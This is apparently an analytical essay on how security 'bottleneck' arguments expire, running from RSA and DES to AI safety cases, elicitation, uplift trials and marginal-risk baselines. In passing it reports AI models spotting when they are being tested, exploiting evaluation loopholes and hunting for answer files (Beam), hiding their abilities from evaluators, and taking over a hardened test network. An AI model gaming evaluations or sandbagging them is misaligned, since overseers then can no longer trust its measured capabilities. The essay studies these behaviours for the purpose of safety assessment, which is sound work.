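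Atkins and colleagues were more careful about the next target, the 512-bit (155-digit) numbers that many RSA users then relied on. They estimated that factoring one with their own method would take at least 500,000 mips-years (a mips-year is a year's work by a computer that executes a million instructions a second). But they warned that a newer method might do better, and advised against any firm prediction. In 1999, a team used the newer method to factor a 512-bit number in about 8,000 mips-years, roughly one-sixtieth of the estimate.

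The 1977 challenge had an expiry date of April 1, 1982. Rivest had written it down, but the magazine column left it out, and no one involved remembered it until after the message was decoded.

### The cost of breaking DES

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Its keys were 56 bits long, so an attacker could find one by trying up to 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion, possibilities. That year, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a purpose-built machine costing $20 million could find a key within a day.

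Two decades later, officials still described the attack as impractical. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (1998) quotes March 1998 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that decrypting one message had taken 14,000 ordinary computers four months, and that "obviously these kinds of resources are not available to the FBI".

That July the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a single machine. EFF said the machine had cost less than $250,000 and taken less than a year to build. It was a personal computer connected to a large array of custom chips built only to test keys, which together tested more than 88 billion keys a second. At that speed, it had tried only about a quarter of the possible keys when it found the right one. An average search would have taken between four and five days.

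The testimony was accurate about what a network of ordinary computers had needed, but it was wrong that nothing else could do the same job. Diffie and Hellman had described the alternative 21 years earlier, and the FBI could have afforded the $250,000.

One group could break DES with a machine in its office before the public could. In 2012, two security researchers launched an online service that let members of the public recover a DES key in about 24 hours, according to WordDisk's *Deep Crack*.

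### Key sizes with years attached

Around 2000, Lenstra and Verheul turned this experience into a method in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*. Someone who wants to protect data until a certain year looks up the key size for that year. In *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (2020), Giry and Bulens offer an online calculator that does this with Lenstra and Verheul's equations.

The method needs a starting point. A shorter version of the paper, also called *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, explains that organisations can rarely identify their attackers, let alone measure their power. Instead of guessing, the model assumes that DES was secure enough for business until 1982, and asks what would be equally secure in a later year. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, attackers gain two thirds of a bit a year. If their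 budgets also double every ten years, they gain another tenth of a bit. The key size for year y is therefore

56 + (y − 1982) × (2/3 + 1/10),

which gives 70 bits for 2000 and 93 bits for 2030, after rounding up. RSA keys have to grow faster, because the model also assumes that factoring methods will keep improving at their past pace.

Users of the model choose the year themselves, based on how long the secret must last. Suppose an organisation needs five years to replace its encryption, and its messages must stay secret for ten. The last message sent under the old system must then stay secret until year 15. An eavesdropper can record messages now and wait to decrypt them, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) says that adversaries are already doing so.

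Government guidance sets dates for retiring whole families of encryption. A large quantum computer, which exploits quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster, could break RSA at any practical key size. According to AppViewX's *A Closer Look at NIST’s Deadlines to Deprecate Legacy Encryption Algorithms*, a draft schedule from NIST, the US standards agency, would have discouraged RSA and similar methods from 2030 and ended their use by 2035. The final report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), appeared in October 2026 and identifies which "post-quantum" methods should replace the old ones. An executive order had already set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the government's most important systems and 2035 for the rest.

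These are deadlines for replacing equipment. They do not predict when a suitable quantum computer will exist, so RSA may not remain safe until 2035.

### The lattice results of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results that cast doubt on some of the replacements. Several post-quantum standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, because some lattice problems seem hard even for quantum computers. To save time and memory, the standards use structured lattices, which have an extra algebraic pattern. One of Anthropic's models found a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern.

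The computer scientist Aaronson concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography are not really post-quantum. But CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by experts, some of whom had seen the results two weeks earlier, found that the attack "falls far short" of compromising the current standards. The attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of those standards, and no one will ever run a computation of that size.

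Both statements can be true because the result is asymptotic, meaning it describes how difficulty grows as a problem gets very large. Suppose, for illustration, that the old attack on a lattice of size n takes 2^n steps and the new one takes 2^(20 × (log2 n)²).

| Size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 steps | 2^1280 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^4096 steps | 2^2880 steps |

At size 256 the new attack is useless. At size 4,096 it is much better than the old one, although both are still impossible to carry out. If someone improved the method so that the 20 became a 3, the new attack would need 2^192 steps at size 256, which is fewer than the old one needs.

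The real standards use components of fixed size. In ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two that CIRG discusses, that size is 256. The standards reach higher security levels by adding components, while the new attack has its advantage when the components get larger. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore advised people who already use these standards to do nothing for now, since a rushed change could introduce mistakes. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will make the standards any easier to break.

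On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its standards. It also said it was "prudent and urgent" for the field to re-evaluate its projections, given how capable AI has become as an analytic tool. The projections are the right thing to re-examine because they forecast how fast attacks will improve based on decades when human mathematicians did the work.

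Governments drew different conclusions about timing. NIST told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move to post-quantum methods, while Britain's NCSC kept its existing timetable (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). Neither suggested staying with RSA. CIRG points out that a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack requires.

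The American urgency may have another cause. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies said on December 2 that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". It was unclear whether the statement referred to Anthropic's lattice work. Outsiders cannot account for discoveries withheld from them when they estimate how soon an argument will expire.

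### A formula for the expiry date

The reasoning behind key sizes also works for other resources. The expiry date of a bottleneck argument is the date after which nobody should rely on it without new evidence. Suppose an attack now needs an amount N of some resource, the attacker has an amount A, and the amount needed halves every h months. The argument then lasts

h × log2(N/A) months,

where log2 counts how many times N has to halve to reach A. If the attack needs 4,096 units and the attacker has 16, the ratio is 256, or eight halvings. The argument lasts four years if each halving takes six months, and two years if each takes three.

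An error in estimating the attacker's resources matters less than an error in h, which affects every halving. If the attacker has 32 units instead of 16, the argument expires one halving sooner, or six months in the slower case. The central guess for the cost of AI training is a tenfold fall each year, which corresponds to a halving every 3.6 months and would close this gap in 29 months. At the published estimate of 3-fold a year, the gap would close in about five years, and at 60-fold, in about 16 months.

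Attackers can also grow richer or buy more equipment. If their resources double every g months, the two rates add, and the argument lasts log2(N/A) / (1/h + 1/g) months. With h at six months and g at 24, it lasts a little over three years instead of four.

### What the formula misses

The formula assumes steady progress along one route to one well-defined harm, but RSA-129 fell to a series of new methods, each of which brought a large jump. A more recent jump came in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that its researchers, working with Mythos, had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. The attack affected no production system. According to CyberScoop, it halved HAWK's effective key strength.

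A single discovery that halves a scheme's strength from 128 bits to 64 cuts the attacker's work by a factor of 2^64, about 18 quintillion. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, they would take 96 years to give an attacker the same advantage.

An analyst can allow for jumps by adding a yearly chance that someone finds a shortcut. Suppose the formula gives four years, but each year there is a 10 percent chance of a discovery that removes the bottleneck at once. The argument then has a 66 percent chance (0.9 to the fourth power) of still holding at its calculated expiry date. To be 90 percent sure that it still holds, the analyst would have to set the expiry date at one year. The yearly chance of a discovery is the hard part to estimate, and AI models that do research probably make past experience a poor guide to it.

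A change in method can also make N the wrong thing to measure. This happened in voice cloning when recordings of strangers replaced recordings of the target. It also happened when attackers could download a model instead of training one.

Some resource requirements stop falling. The amount of recorded speech needed to copy a voice fell from about 30 seconds in 2020 to three in 2023, which is more than three halvings. At that pace it would reach about a third of a second in 2026, but at least one recent system does badly with less than two seconds. This limit protects hardly anyone, since most people have been recorded speaking for at least two seconds.

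Vague thresholds can distort expiry dates as much as wrong rates do. Helmus thought a high-quality video needed "many thousands" of images, while hobbyists use about 20 for still images. If "many thousands" means 4,000, the first requirement is 200 times the second, a difference of 7.6 halvings. If each halving takes six months, the choice of what counts as a harmful deepfake would alone move the expiry date by almost four years.

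### Claims and intervals

Among the resource arguments whose dates are known, some lasted much longer than others. The table lists the first published demonstration separately from the time when people without special resources could do the same.

| Claim | Made | First demonstration | Wide availability | Time to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The RSA-129 message will never be recovered | 1977 | 1994 | By 2015 | 17 years; at most 38 years |
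| The FBI lacks the resources to break DES | March 1998 | July 1998 | 2012 | 4 months; 14 years |
| Withholding GPT-2 will limit copying at first | February 2019 | August 2019 | November 2019 | 6 months; 9 months |
| High-quality deepfakes need "many thousands" of images (Helmus) | July 2022 | None at that quality | Still images only, by December 2024 | About 2.4 years, for still images |
| Exploit writing will depend on human experts in the near term (NCSC) | January 2024 | April 2026 | Not yet | 27 months to the demonstration |
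| Fully automated advanced cyberattacks are unlikely to 2027 (NCSC) | May 2025 | December 2026, in a simulation | Not yet | 19 months to the demonstration |
| Lack of practical skill is a major barrier to biological weapons (Ouagrham-Gormley) | 2014 | None | None | 12 years so far |

The 2015 date for RSA comes from *Factoring as a Service*, in which Valenta and colleagues factored 512-bit numbers in under four hours for about $75 of rented computing. Those numbers are 26 digits longer than RSA-129, so factoring RSA-129 must have become affordable for an ordinary person before then.

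An interval in the table does not always mean somebody was wrong. The NCSC's 2024 assessment covered a period that ended before the demonstration, OpenAI expected only to slow others down, and the cyberattack of December 2026 was a simulation.

The starting dates are also partly arbitrary. DES appears to have lasted four months because an official happened to testify shortly before EFF finished its machine. If someone had made the same claim in 1977, the interval would have been 21 years. The intervals in the table therefore depend on how late people were still offering a reassurance, as well as on how long the bottleneck held.

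The gap between demonstration and wide availability is more informative. It was 14 years for DES and may have been as long as 21 for RSA-129, but only three months for GPT-2. Others would have had to build or rent a machine like EFF's to crack DES, whereas anyone could copy GPT-2's weights once OpenAI released them. Three cases cannot establish a trend, but every open-weight model can be copied just as easily. For closed models, the gap depends on a company's decisions, which is why the ability to write advanced exploits could exist for months without reaching most criminals.

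### How well experts forecast the change

Few forecasts about misuse are precise enough to score. In a 2025 study of AI and epidemics, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The median rose to 1.5 percent when experts were asked to suppose that an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems.

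The median expert did not expect a model to do this before 2030. When the institute and SecureBio made the comparison, they found that a model released in April 2025 had already done it. The median forecast, made only months earlier by experts in the field, was about five years too late.

The risk has not necessarily risen fivefold. The 1.5 percent is a judgement about what such a model would mean for the world, and nobody can check a probability that small against a few years of experience. The experts might also revise their estimate if they learned that a model could pass the test so soon, since they may have imagined a more capable system when they answered.

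In the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, fewer people completed the core tasks than forecasters had expected, with or without AI. Experts had been too slow to predict what a model could answer, but they overestimated what beginners could do with its answers.

In cyber evaluations, AISI expected its hardened network to resist AI models for much longer than it did. Models have also tended to reach test scores sooner than experts forecast. This suggests a rough rule that arguments that depend on a model failing a test need an early expiry date, while those that depend on people failing at physical work have so far warranted a later one. Both parts of the rule rest on very few forecasts, and the laboratory result concerns models from mid-2025.

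### The arguments that nobody remembers

Any collection of failed reassurances makes reassurances seem to fail sooner than they do, because protections that still hold rarely get reported. People retell the story of RSA-129, for example, because the message was recovered.

Suppose that analysts made 100 bottleneck arguments five years ago. Twenty have failed, after two years on average, and 80 still hold. Someone who collects only the failures will conclude that such arguments last about two years, which suggests a failure rate of 50 percent a year. The correct calculation counts all the time during which an argument could have failed. The 20 failures contribute 40 years and the 80 survivors contribute 400, so the rate is

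20 / 440 = 4.5 percent a year,

about one-eleventh of the first figure. The seven claims in the table cannot support such a calculation, since most are there because something happened to them.

Cryptography also has some long-lasting successes. DES's successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), has keys of at least 128 bits, 72 more than DES. Even if computing power keeps doubling every 18 months, trying every 128-bit key will not be as easy as EFF's search was until about 2106. AES has been the US standard since 2001, and the attack that Anthropic reported in July 2026 works only against a weakened version. A shortcut could still invalidate this estimate, as one did for RSA-129, but experts have not found a practical one in 25 years of trying.

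Nuclear weapons are the best-known case outside computing. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to test whether a country without secret information could design a nuclear weapon. It assigned the work to physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, who could use only public sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts considered credible.

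The experiment tested only design. Nobody built the weapon, and the physicists could assume their imaginary country already had the nuclear material. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge can therefore still hold, because a credible design on paper is not enough to produce a weapon its makers can trust. But the result showed that secrecy about basic design was weak protection even in the 1960s.

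The material for nuclear weapons has remained scarce because producing enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium takes large industrial plants, which governments and inspectors can watch. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Scarcity doesn't fully explain the difference, since many countries that could have made the material chose not to because of treaties, alliances or the fear of provoking their neighbours. For groups without state backing, scarcity has probably been the main obstacle.

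### Do physical bottlenecks last longer?

The nuclear case suggests that physical bottlenecks outlast informational ones. There is good reason to expect this, because copying a file costs almost nothing, while a second kilogram of enriched uranium costs about as much as the first. Physical material also gets used up, has to be transported, and leaves traces that inspectors can look for.

Two of the cases above do not fit the pattern. The scarcity of computer chips offers little protection from a model whose owner has published the weights, even though chips are physical objects. An AES key, which is pure information, has outlasted most of the physical obstacles in the table.

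A better distinction is whether each attack needs its own supply of the scarce resource. Somebody has to pay only once for a training run, a method for factoring numbers, a weapon design or a dataset of strangers' voices, and then everyone can use the result. But every nuclear weapon needs its own material, and every encrypted message can have its own key, so one attacker's success does not help the next.

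Laboratory skill falls between these cases. Experts need to write down what they can put into words only once, and AI models already supply much of it. Each person has to learn the hands-on skills anew, so those should stay scarce for longer. Automated laboratories could change that, because a procedure developed on one machine can be copied to every other machine of its kind. Each new user would still have to obtain or rent the supplies, space and staff to run such a laboratory.

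## How safety cases and evaluations handle scarce resources

Bottleneck arguments expire, so anyone who relies on one needs a way to write it down and test it. Engineers in dangerous industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they decommission the system. For an AI model, the simplest safety case is an inability argument, which is an argument that the model is too weak to cause a given harm even without safeguards.

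### The inability argument, premise by premise

The version that Clymer and colleagues set out has six premises:

1. Testers have worked out how people could use the model to cause the harm, or how it could do so by itself, if nothing restricted it.
2. They have designed safe "proxy tasks" that any model capable of these strategies should be able to do.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after extra training on them.
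4. That training reliably brings out what the model can do.
5. The model will keep failing the tasks throughout its deployment, even as it learns or people modify it.
6. The testers are good enough at finding harmful strategies to compete with real attackers.

The proxy tasks support a conclusion only when the model fails them. A chatbot that can't answer basic questions about a weapon presumably can't guide someone through making one, but a chatbot that answers them may still be useless in a laboratory. Once a model passes a proxy task, the developer has to find a harder task or a different argument. This has already happened with many written biology tests, on which AI models now outscore specialists.

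The fifth premise is a forecast, so it can fail even if every test result was correct. A model may learn from its conversations with users, or someone may train it further for a harmful purpose. Programmers may also write better scaffolding, the software that helps a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

Clymer and colleagues suggest two ways to support this premise. The developer can keep testing the model after release, as long as it can still withdraw the model if the results change. Or it can demonstrate a margin of safety, for instance by showing that the model fails even much easier versions of the dangerous task. The expiry formula converts such a margin into a date, given a rate of progress. The safety case also covers only a fixed deployment window, and extending the window requires a new assessment.

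A developer cannot enforce a deployment window for an open-weight model, because users keep their copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that a safety case for an open-weight model may need more foresight. For such a model, the fifth premise has to hold for as long as anyone has a copy and wants to use it.

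### A weak model or an unskilled user

People who argue that a model is safe often claim both that the model cannot help and that the user cannot do the rest of the work. Only the first claim is an inability argument, because the second is about people, laboratories and supplies rather than the model.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives results for Beam, an open-weight model the company released in November 2026. Beam scored 52 percent on practical virology questions, compared with 21 percent for human experts. On questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, it scored 61 percent, about twice the reference level for experts and the highest of 13 open-weight models.

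These scores make it hard to claim that Beam cannot help. Reflection still rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", partly because of "real-world barriers to misuse that lie outside the model". This may be right, since few novices completed the core tasks in the Active Site trial. But Reflection did not test those barriers with Beam, and says that its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

The two claims need different evidence because they can become false at different times. A better model can suddenly make the first one false, while a cheap laboratory service could make the second one false without any change to the model. A low success rate in a trial does not show which claim is true. Suppose 5 percent of novices succeed at a task that requires a good plan and then practical work. The invented figures below illustrate two possible explanations.

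| Main obstacle | Have a good plan | Succeed, given a good plan | Succeed overall | Succeed overall if a new model gives everyone a good plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Unskilled user | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |

An evaluator who records only a 5 percent success rate cannot tell whether the next model will double that rate or multiply it by ten, so evaluators have to record where each attempt failed.

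### What developers rely on in 2026

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, expected early safety cases to use inability arguments but thought these were unlikely to remain the main focus in the long run. If AI keeps improving, models will eventually demonstrate dangerous capabilities in tests. Developers will then have to argue that safeguards prevent the harm, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, or that the model can be trusted not to cause it.

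For some risks, AI developers have already moved away from inability arguments, which claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still used one in May 2025. It let the company deploy a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's danger thresholds. For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead sets out Anthropic's plans to maintain filters that block dangerous exchanges, controls on who can bypass those filters, and protection against theft of the model. OpenAI has also treated its GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability for biological and chemical risk, so it cannot use an inability argument for them in those areas.

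Inability arguments remain in use for higher thresholds, but they are getting harder to make. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy did not yet require one.

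Developers of open-weight models cannot switch to control arguments so easily, because Clymer and colleagues hold that these arguments require secure weights. Beam refuses or deflects 89 percent of harmful requests in Reflection's tests, but users can remove this behaviour with further training. The developer must therefore show that the model is too weak to cause serious harm, that users face other barriers, or that the release adds little to what people can already get. Reflection combines the last two arguments.

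### Matching the test to the attacker

A test of a bottleneck has to specify who faces it. Goemans and colleagues describe each threat by an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, the developer claims that a model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. To check this, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do without the model, preferably from experiments in which both groups have only the internet.

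Participants in a trial should obviously have the same level of skill as the people whose misuse of the model is the concern. To compare Beam with Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model, Reflection recruited people who had at most an undergraduate-level education and had not studied science beyond school. But Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. A trial on people with less training cannot show that a model is safe when people with that background use it.

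Reflection gave its participants five hours and let them use only the AI model, while a real attacker could spend months and consult other sources. Results from such a trial may therefore underestimate what a patient novice could do.

The attacker's budget also matters. Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes a Princeton study of how cheaply an attacker could improve an AI agent for offensive cyber work. About $36 of computing raised the agent's success rate on a standard set of security puzzles by over 40 percent in relative terms, like a rise from 50 to 70 percent. An evaluator who tested only the original agent would have underestimated the capability that almost any attacker could afford.

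Cyber attacks suit this kind of improvement because an attacker can usually see whether an attempt worked and try again. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 40 percent. An evaluator who allows one attempt and reports 5 percent has measured only the risk from an attacker who stops after one try. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), the Princeton paper, recommends that evaluators increase the number of attempts and steps until results stop improving, and show that they have reached that point.

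Two results from 2026 support this advice. On a set of ten computer-based biology tasks, Beam averaged 28 percent over all its attempts but 52 percent when only the best of three attempts counted. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened network in all 12 of its runs at a median cost of $168 per run, so a $150 spending limit would have hidden at least half of those successes.

#### How hard to try

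Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes matching that effort to what a motivated attacker would do. One team the paper cites used tools, better prompting and other elicitation techniques to raise scores on a cyber benchmark by up to 20 times.

Google DeepMind considers it an open question how much elicitation is enough, since someone can always improve a model a little more. Goemans and colleagues say the answer depends on the attacker. Evaluators may need only limited effort to represent a novice, but to represent a state agency they need the best known methods, and even these may not be enough if the agency has private training data. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest setting the danger threshold low enough to allow for that possibility.

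Even careful developers can leave basic elicitation techniques out of their evaluations. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had done this in some of its own, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models' capabilities was low.

Models have become harder to test. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, they increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. During one of Reflection's biology tests, Beam searched for files that might contain the expected answers but found nothing useful.

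Elicitation can't fix a test that measures the wrong resource. The template by Goemans and colleagues tests whether a model raises an attacker's skill, and they acknowledge that it does not yet cover larger or more frequent attacks. A tool that made phishing 50 times cheaper without making anyone better at it could pass. Evaluators also have to measure the cost per success for attacks that used to be too slow to repeat.

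### The Beam trial

Uplift also depends on the comparison group. Reflection asked 20 people to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. A specialist scored the plans against 14 weighted criteria, and nobody did any laboratory work.

The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero, so both medians were zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, about 85 percent of that group's total. Without that person, the group's average would have been about 1.1.

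Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant but calls it evidence of a "slight" safety advantage for Beam. It also concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, which the trial cannot support because no group worked without an AI model.

The low scores are also inconclusive because the groups were so small. If Beam enabled one novice in five to make real progress, a group of ten would still include at most one such person 38 percent of the time. That person's score could also matter more than the group's median, since a single capable attacker may be enough to cause serious harm.

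Reflection treats the trial as only one piece of evidence. Its "Limited" rating means Beam does not materially increase the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models". If Kimi K3 had already removed an important bottleneck, Beam could remove it too and still be rated "Limited".

### The moving baseline

An assessment of marginal risk compares a new model with existing tools, so every release raises the baseline for the next one. For example, a hypothetical rule might let a developer release a model if it raises a novice's chance of completing some dangerous step by no more than three percentage points over the best model already available. If the chance is 2 percent without AI, and ten successive releases from several developers each add exactly three points, it reaches 32 percent.

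| Model | Chance of completing the step | Added since the previous model | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | | |
| Release 1 | 5% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Release 2 | 8% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Release 5 | 17% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Release 10 | 32% | 3 points | 30 points |

Every release follows the rule, but the chance of success has risen 16-fold. If 1,000 people attempt the step, 320 now complete it instead of 20.

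Trials would not reveal the problem if they compared each model only with its predecessor. To detect a rise from 14 to 17 percent with 80 percent reliability, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group. With a few dozen people, they would usually find no significant difference, and this could happen in ten successive comparisons. But fewer than 30 people per group would be enough to detect the full rise from 2 to 32 percent, so testing against a fixed baseline is more informative and requires fewer participants.

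Some assessments use a baseline. Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk without any language models, from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert advice, and then estimate how much language models add. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons is based on what a team could do with a model that it could not do in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. One of OpenAI's thresholds similarly uses 2021 as its baseline.

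#### The case for marginal risk

Comparing a model with current tools is still the best way to judge what a single release will change. If attackers can already download Kimi K3, withholding a weaker model takes nothing away from them, while legitimate users lose its benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that the comparison helps people decide how closely to check each model. Open-weight models that surpass the best closed models would get the most thorough testing and outside audits, and those far behind would get lighter checks.

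Developers also have reason to pay particular attention to marginal risk for open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI explains that it gave more weight to the risk gpt-oss added beyond existing technology because it could do little to intervene after release. It compared a version of gpt-oss retrained for harmful tasks with rival open-weight models that had no such retraining. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which errs on the side of caution.

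Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the careful company will no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. This is a serious argument, but every developer can make it at once, each pointing to the others' models as the reason its own adds little risk.

An assessment should report both baselines, because the current one helps a developer decide about one release, but only a fixed one shows whether the bottleneck still protects the public. Anthropic's policy partly meets this standard. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. When marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its oversight trust must both approve the risk report.

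### What could defeat the argument

Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a reason to doubt that the evidence supports a claim. Goemans and colleagues identify several for cyber inability arguments:

- Attackers may use methods that governments keep secret, so the list of threats is incomplete.
- Commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly on.
- Separate test scores may miss what a model can do when it combines its abilities.
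- Outside developers may improve the model without telling anyone.
- Harm from a new kind of attack may spread faster than the developer can notice and respond.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) turns such doubts into a checklist. The checklist includes whether "uplift" has the same meaning throughout the argument and whether the analyst has allowed for attackers with undisclosed tools. Another entry describes a developer who notices that a proxy task is unusually hard and replaces it with an easier one. A model's failure at a very hard task is weak evidence about whether it can do harm that requires less capability.

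Barrett and colleagues also had copies of a small OpenAI language model estimate how likely each of eight defeaters was to hold. The estimates for seven of them were between 62 and 73 percent. The estimate for the eighth, that the model would deliberately hide its abilities even from evaluators who retrain it, was 19 percent. These figures are weak evidence because they are a language model's guesses about an example on which nobody had done further safety work.

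Their calculation of overall confidence is more useful. If a fragment of a safety case has seven independent parts that must all hold, 95 percent confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3 percent confidence in each part. With 95 percent confidence in each part, confidence in the conclusion is only 0.95^7, or about 70 percent. Hardly anyone can be 99.3 percent sure that attackers will not find a substitute for a scarce resource next year.

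Independent arguments for the same conclusion make a safety case stronger. If two independent arguments would each be enough to establish safety, and each has a 90 percent chance of being sound, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one is sound. But "the model cannot help" and "the user cannot do the rest" are not independent if both depend on the same trial with novices.

People who build a safety case for their own product also want it to succeed, so Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing challengers inside and outside the company to look for flaws. They cite an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. Clymer and colleagues similarly propose that regulators review the safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous.

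### When to test again

A developer can retest on a fixed schedule, when a model becomes more capable, or when something changes in the outside world.

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months | Rapid changes between reports |
| Capability gain | Anthropic analyses a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed | Cheaper tools, rivals' releases and other changes outside the company |
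| Outside event | Goemans and colleagues call for a new review when the threat changes | Events that nobody notices or discloses |

Testing on a schedule catches gradual changes that nobody has noticed, but longer intervals let larger changes build up between tests. If the cost of an attack falls tenfold a year, it falls 3.2-fold in six months and 1.8-fold in three. Shorter intervals leave less time for each round of testing. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its staff were improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

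Capability triggers usually include a safety buffer, so that the developer has time to prepare before a model becomes dangerous. Google DeepMind describes buffers measured in months or in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for improvements in methods. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding, plus extra training that uses a tenth of the original computation. Once a model exceeds either allowance, the developer has to prepare a new safety case.

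The true size of a buffer is hard to know. Anthropic's earlier policy called for a sixfold buffer, but the company admitted that its evaluations in one area were not designed to show whether the buffer was that large, and that its methods could not confidently predict how much a model would improve.

Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish reports on a regular schedule. The company must also publish an analysis when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy's timing rules list no outside event that would require a new analysis, although a rival's open-weight release or a new laboratory service could remove a bottleneck while Anthropic's models stay the same.

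Government bodies provide examples of two of these triggers. AISI tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and then a stronger one within about a month, so its testing followed the models' progress. NIST responded to an outside event when it assessed Anthropic's lattice results within three days and called for new projections. In its 2024 forecast, the NCSC advised readers to keep its assumption about "transformative AI" under review but named no date or measurement that would require a review.

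The three triggers fail in different circumstances, so a safety case should use all of them. The outside events should include the ones that have ended bottlenecks before, such as a large price drop, an open-weight release, a new method or a service that sells the result.

### What a well-stated argument would record

In Anthropic's policy, the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons is based on the "scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier". A model crosses the threshold if it lets a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. The policy specifies the resource, the attacker and the baseline, but it gives no evidence that expertise is the main barrier and sets no deadline for checking that it still is.

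A complete record would have seven parts. The middle column of the table gives each part's source, and "inferred" marks parts that follow from the cases in the preceding sections. The last column fills in the record for Helmus's 2022 argument about deepfakes, as an analyst might have done at the time.

| Part | Basis | Deepfakes in July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Anthropic's threshold | Thousands of images of the target |
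| Actors | Goemans and colleagues | A foreign government that wants to deceive the public; a man who wants to humiliate a former partner |
| Evidence of necessity | Inferred: crude edits often worked as well as deepfakes | The best videos used many hours of footage; no evidence that humiliating someone requires this quality |
| Known substitutes | Inferred: strangers' data, downloaded models and purpose-built machines all replaced a scarce resource | Models trained on other people's faces, as demonstrated in 2019 |
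| Indicator to watch | Buhl and colleagues | The fewest images of a person from which software can make a video that viewers take for real |
| Expiry date | Buhl and colleagues; Clymer and colleagues | July 2023 |
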